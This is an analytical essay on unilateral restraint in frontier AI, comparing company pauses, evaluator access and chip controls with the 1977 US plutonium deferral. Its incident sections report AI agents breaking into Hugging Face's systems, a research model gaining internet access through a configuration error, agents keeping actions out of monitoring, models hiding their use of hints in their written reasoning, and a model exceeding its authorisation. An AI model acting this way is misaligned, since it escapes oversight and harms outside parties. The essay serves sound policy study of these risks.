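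OpenAI made the most explicit early commitment. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it could not train compliance with its policies or users' preferences into the chain of thought, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's thinking. It also hid the full chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, partly to keep competitors from learning from it. Hiding the text made the restraint easier, since OpenAI had less commercial reason to polish text that customers never saw.

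In a July 2025 paper, more than forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged developers to measure how well people could monitor their models' reasoning. They wanted companies to consider the results when deciding how to train and release models. The first two authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who later joined OpenAI. The paper showed that the idea had support inside rival companies, but it did not bind any of them.

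OpenAI then reported in 2026 that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had decreased. This can happen even if a company never trains directly on the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may drift into shorthand that people cannot follow. Training on the final answers can also change the reasoning, because the same network produces both. The researchers had warned about these effects in 2025. A developer that wanted to keep reasoning readable might therefore have to give up some ordinary training as well, which would be a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI had accepted in 2024.

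A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when it is readable. In 2025 Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether its models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only about a quarter of the cases where it had relied on a hint. Written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, and oversight matters most for those tasks.

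### Withheld models and training pauses

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his view that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had listed evidence that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and its abandoned pause pledge. Mowshowitz reviewed both men's lists in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepted that Amodei's examples involved large sacrifices by Anthropic. But he thought that other considerations had forced the company's decisions in several cases.

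OpenAI paused some of its training after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI was also finding evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

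The company used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays for research. The monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. Many Astra experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

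The new protections soon failed. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

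Outside researchers had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, discovered it in a review earlier in the year and reported it in October. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

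On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than either training pause, since the company gave up sales of a model that was nearly ready. But it also protected OpenAI's business from the damage a faulty product would have done, so rivals whose models did not have this fault had no obvious reason to follow.

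### Outside evaluators, and how others responded

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because he feared that agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to admit independent evaluators, then democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

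Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this let others watch Anthropic without making it slow down. Amodei considered the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, though he wrote that companies and governments did not have to take his three steps in strict order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also made any slowdown conditional on China not overtaking the United States and its allies.

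Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On 29 September Meta nevertheless joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Musk's company in signing a voluntary White House accord, in which they promised to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*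 (2026) took the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate the industry for now. The companies had still not settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

President Trump supported outside evaluation but not a slowdown. He argued that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*) and later praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). In China, the state-run Global Times said Amodei's plan was meant to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for restricting sales of advanced chips to China made that accusation easy to make. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither accepted a limit on the pace of development.

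### What the evaluators could see by December

Anthropic kept much of its promise within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Employees could talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models were built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

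METR had the most access of any evaluator. Some others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and planned to pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this conflict of interest with an open letter in which evaluators asked that there be no such commercial ties.

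The access has produced at least one result inconvenient for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. In November METR estimated, from internal data and interviews with staff, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them were Korbak and Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. Both said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with evaluators.

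OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. This gives outsiders a chance to check how much of the models' reasoning is still readable.

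Apollo can publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, but it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In December he wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving evaluators the full access its chief executive had described, partly because both had valuable secrets to protect. OpenAI had followed Anthropic's example, but without a shared standard it could decide how closely to follow it.

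### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went beyond inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

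The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Amodei called that very substantial when leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay had not followed any security incident, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company moved more staff to security and monitoring and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems.

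Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, safety and security. This is closer to design restraint than the delay is, because it limits a method of development, though only by postponing it for two weeks. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and wanted the law to require a wait. The period Anthropic adopted on its own is at most about a quarter as long as he recommended.

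Outsiders could not easily check either measure. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the whole exercise, accepts that the company moved some date. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knew the original schedule, and it would decide for itself when the work was good enough. METR's researchers were better placed to check than anyone else outside the company.

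The delay's commercial cost is also hard to see. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models, but it had released others on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of Amodei's essay, according to figures in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the six-week delay, but investors did not treat it as a serious loss. Any real cost would come later, if a rival used the time to overtake Anthropic.

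## What carries over from plutonium to AI

A rival could use Anthropic's delay to overtake it, or could slow down as well. France and Japan had a comparable choice after April 1977. The condition below is only an aid to thought for comparing such cases, since no government or company reasons this neatly:

**A follower gives up a technology when V − S < L + E**

V is the technology's expected value to the follower, and S is the value of any substitute the leader offers. L is the leader's leverage, meaning the loss the follower expects from refusing, after allowing for the chance that the leader is bluffing. E is the weight the follower gives to the leader's example. The numbers are illustrative and can be compared only within a row.

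| Possible follower | V | S | L | E | V − S | L + E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Tokai plant, 1977 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 90 | 55 | Goes ahead |
| South Korea, French plant, 1975 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 | Gives up |
| Rival AI company, new design | 60 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 15 | Goes ahead |
| Rival state, if it could earn chips by complying | 100 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 95 | 32 | Goes ahead |

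Japan depended on American fuel, but a break with an ally would have hurt the United States too, so Washington's usable leverage was moderate. The example of US restraint counts for zero in South Korea's case, because the United States still planned to reprocess when Seoul gave in.

The example changes the outcome only when V − S lies between L and L + E. South Korea would have given up its plant without the example, while Japan would have done so only if it gave the example a weight of more than 40. The example is more likely to have mattered in the French and West German export halts, because those sales earned little and a small push could have been enough. Japan's concessions also fit the model. Japan might have lost 15 by postponing the plutonium conversion plant for two years, well below the 50 it stood to lose by refusing.

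Now suppose the new AI design is worth only 20 to the rival company. V − S falls to 10, which is more than the leverage of 5 but less than the total of 15, so the rival follows because of the leader's example. But the leader's exit can also raise the rival's gain. If customers who want the abandoned design move to the rival and add 10 to the design's value, V − S rises to 20 and the rival goes ahead, partly because the leader stopped. This effect was weak in 1977, since the American deferral sent Cogema and BNFL almost no customers. It is probably stronger in AI, where customers can switch suppliers without waiting for a new plant.

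### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

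If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most Δ ÷ e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

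No team in this race model can leave the race, threaten a rival, offer a substitute or set an example. The leader can be more cautious only by giving up some of its lead. The condition for following includes those other choices but omits the model's assumption, important for AI, that a disaster harms the follower as much as the leader.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, works out what shared danger does to the choice between building and holding back. Building costs 1, and a sole builder who avoids disaster takes 10 from the other player. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose 10. One player's expected payoffs are then:

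| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so a leader's restraint can work. But this depends on the assumed 50 per cent chance of disaster. If Grace's other payoffs stay the same, the leader's choice matters only to players who put that chance between 45 and 90 per cent. Players with a lower estimate will build regardless of what the rival does, and those with a higher one will never build.

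Governments and AI developers may also disagree among themselves about the danger. Japanese officials in 1977 thought it unlikely that anyone would make bombs from power-station plutonium, and the idle US reprocessing plant at Barnwell gave them no new evidence about that risk. Similarly, a rival AI developer who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent learns nothing new about that chance when another developer holds back.

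*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed over time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger starts when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Pacing, or slowing down to match safety, pays both companies better than racing if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they forgo. For example, if joint progress at full speed would raise profits by 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half that speed, pacing gives up 10 points of growth, so it pays better when the risk is above 10 per cent a year. In a middle range of risk, however, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other.

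In the pacing pattern, the leader waits while the follower continues at full speed, and both hold back only after the follower has caught up. So a rival that keeps training during Anthropic's delay has not necessarily rejected Anthropic's example. Its choice after catching up will be better evidence of whether it has.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the advantage of coming first is so great that rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The results differ because the models assume different prizes and risks, and nobody can yet measure either for real AI companies.

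### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Other governments could see that Barnwell stood idle, but AI development is harder to observe. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that it soon becomes obvious when someone is building a nuclear power station, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Design choices are even harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell from a building whether a developer has trained its model's written reasoning to look acceptable.

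Visibility matters because companies want to know that they are not stopping alone. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, a rival cannot respond in time, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. If news travels faster, each company would rather stop second. When companies only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because each then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

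Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's. But their teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can react, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real companies can also change course, so outside evaluators should help on balance, provided they report quickly.

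Catching up also takes much less time in AI than it did in reprocessing. Even an experienced country took about a decade to build a reprocessing plant, so the United States could wait for years and still reverse its decision. Outside researchers copied GPT-2 within months, and Amodei has said that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An AI leader that stops for a year may fall behind several rivals.

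AI also offers its developers quicker commercial returns than plutonium did. Recycling plutonium offered American utilities only a small saving, and the breeder reactor needed decades of development before it could offer any. AI developers can sell each model as they finish it. Korzekwa expects them to capture the value of their technology more easily than builders of nuclear power stations could, since many of the benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, go to people who do not pay the builder.

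Substitutes are easier to find for AI than they were for plutonium, at least when the restraint concerns a model's design. The United States could offer fresh uranium and some storage, but Japan and France did not trust foreign supply enough to give up plutonium. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable still has a model to sell, as would a rival that did the same. A company that stops training altogether has no such substitute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed giving up only systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building AI tools instead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, expects this to sacrifice more than its supporters hope.

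### Fuel consent rights and chip controls

AI companies have almost no leverage over each other. The American government has more, because it controls exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train models. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

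On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if it will offer companies from China, Russia or some twenty other places more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

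Like the fuel consent right, the new chip rule extends American control beyond the first sale. But a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its owner had to keep returning to the supplier, while a chip works for years after delivery. The consent right also covered what a customer did with the fuel, including the plutonium produced from it. The chip rule mainly governs who gets computing power, although it exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

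The largest difference is what a country can gain by complying. South Korea kept its American loans by dropping the French plant. The United States has not offered China chips in exchange for giving up a dangerous AI design, so China's leverage term for design restraint is close to zero, not the 30 in the table. Chip controls may still make restraint easier by lengthening the American lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful without persuading anyone to follow.

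Washington has also enforced the controls unevenly. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Meanwhile, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales of H200 chips to China faster, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Carter's officials were similarly inconsistent when they argued against plutonium but approved every request to ship spent fuel to European reprocessing plants.

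### What the leader gives up

The United States lost little by the deferral because it had coal, uranium and its own enrichment plants. The companies behind the Barnwell reprocessing plant bore most of the immediate loss. An AI company that gives up its best model is closer to their position than to Carter's, because it loses the product it meant to sell.

How much a company gives up by delaying depends on the size of its lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a company slows down but stays ahead, from dropping out of the race, in which it accepts falling behind. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead. The three-month figure is only an illustration based on Amodei's estimate of a few months, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Still, if leads are anywhere near that short, a company can slow down only briefly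 before losing its lead. The United States did not face this choice over plutonium, because it did not need to win that race.

A company may lose much less by giving up a design than by giving up a model. If models that reason without words never work well at full size, rivals have little reason to give up readable reasoning either. If such models are much more capable, a company that renounces them could give up more than the United States did in 1977, and rivals would have a strong reason not to follow. A company that wants others to copy its restraint therefore has the best chance before anyone has shown that the dangerous design is very useful.

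### The case for going first

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people may underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because they remember arms races better than machines that nobody built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He has said elsewhere that his working list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more study. The nuclear weapons programmes are weak evidence that one state's restraint leads others to follow, though, because South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure.

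Grace's cases bear more directly on whether one party's example can influence others. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, although they have no explicit agreement against it. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and then drew up rules for the rest. Korzekwa adds that climate scientists largely avoided research on cooling the planet artificially until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The editor's influence suggests that a respected AI developer may also be able to sway others, in this case towards restraint.

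Carlsmith gives a reason for a leader to at least show that it is willing to hold back. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, but if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Each side's expectations can then become self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

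A company that falls behind can still make its rivals safer. In one of Grace's examples, a player that spends everything on safety can't finish first, but half of the safety benefit passes to its rival. The player still does best to spend everything on safety, because it would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with an unsafe system.

### The case against

When one company holds back, every other company is still free to continue. Carlsmith, who wants the world to be able to slow down, accepts that a leading company can hold back only for as long as its lead lasts, and that whoever stays in the race still poses the danger. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its pause pledge, that a company needs to stay near the front to do useful safety research. If that is right, Grace's cautious player would have less and less to pass on as it fell behind.

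Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made unilateral restraint easier with earlier technologies. Those technologies often took a long and uncertain time to develop, with no profitable uses along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. The breeder reactor was also slow to develop, offered no early profit and faced strong public opposition in several countries, yet France, Britain and Japan kept their programmes going for many years after the American deferral. Their record is therefore a reason not to expect unilateral restraint to succeed easily in AI, where profits come sooner.

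Neither Maas's essay nor Korzekwa's discusses the 1977 deferral, which would be an awkward case for both. Korzekwa's essay belongs to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Carter was worried about harm to others, but his advisers did not expect much gain from reprocessing. His decision is therefore weak evidence that a leader will resist a large temptation, and no evidence that others will follow a leader who does.

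Korzekwa also argues that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so one country that stays out reduces the total even if nobody follows. Barnwell's closure kept several tonnes of plutonium a year from being separated, whatever France did. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger everyone, so one developer's pause could lower the risk a great deal while it leads, but hardly at all once a less careful rival passes it. Carlsmith estimates that a fully effective worldwide delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. A company acting alone can achieve a reduction only during its lead of weeks or months, and only if its rivals use what it learns.
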